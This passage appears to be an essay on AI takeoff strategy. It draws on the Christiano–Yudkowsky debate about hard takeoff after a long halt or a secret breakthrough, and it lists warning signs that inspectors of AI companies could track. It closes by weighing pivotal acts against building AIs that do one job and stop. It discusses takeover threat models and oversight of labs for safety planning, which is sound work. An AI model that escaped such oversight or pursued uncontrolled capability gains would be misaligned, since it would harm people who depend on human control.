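The original target could also return after years of gradual progress. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. A long halt could create these conditions if it ended without a plan. So could a missing ingredient, an idea that would make existing systems far more capable. A company that found such an idea and kept it secret could move from the middle of a close race to a large lead.

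Public benchmark scores might give little warning of this. It would be more telling if one company's private research sped up much more than its rivals', especially if the company had stopped sharing its methods or selling its best models. Inspectors could ask how long each company's AI can work without help, how much faster its experiments have become, and whether a rival could reproduce the improvement. A widening gap between companies' answers would be more worrying than one company leading a benchmark.

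By then there might be no time to develop a limited AI from scratch. A project that found itself far ahead would have to either use a system it did not understand or wait and lose its lead. Someone who shared Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of fast takeoff could therefore reject pivotal acts as the main plan and still want researchers to work out in advance how to make an AI do one job and stop.
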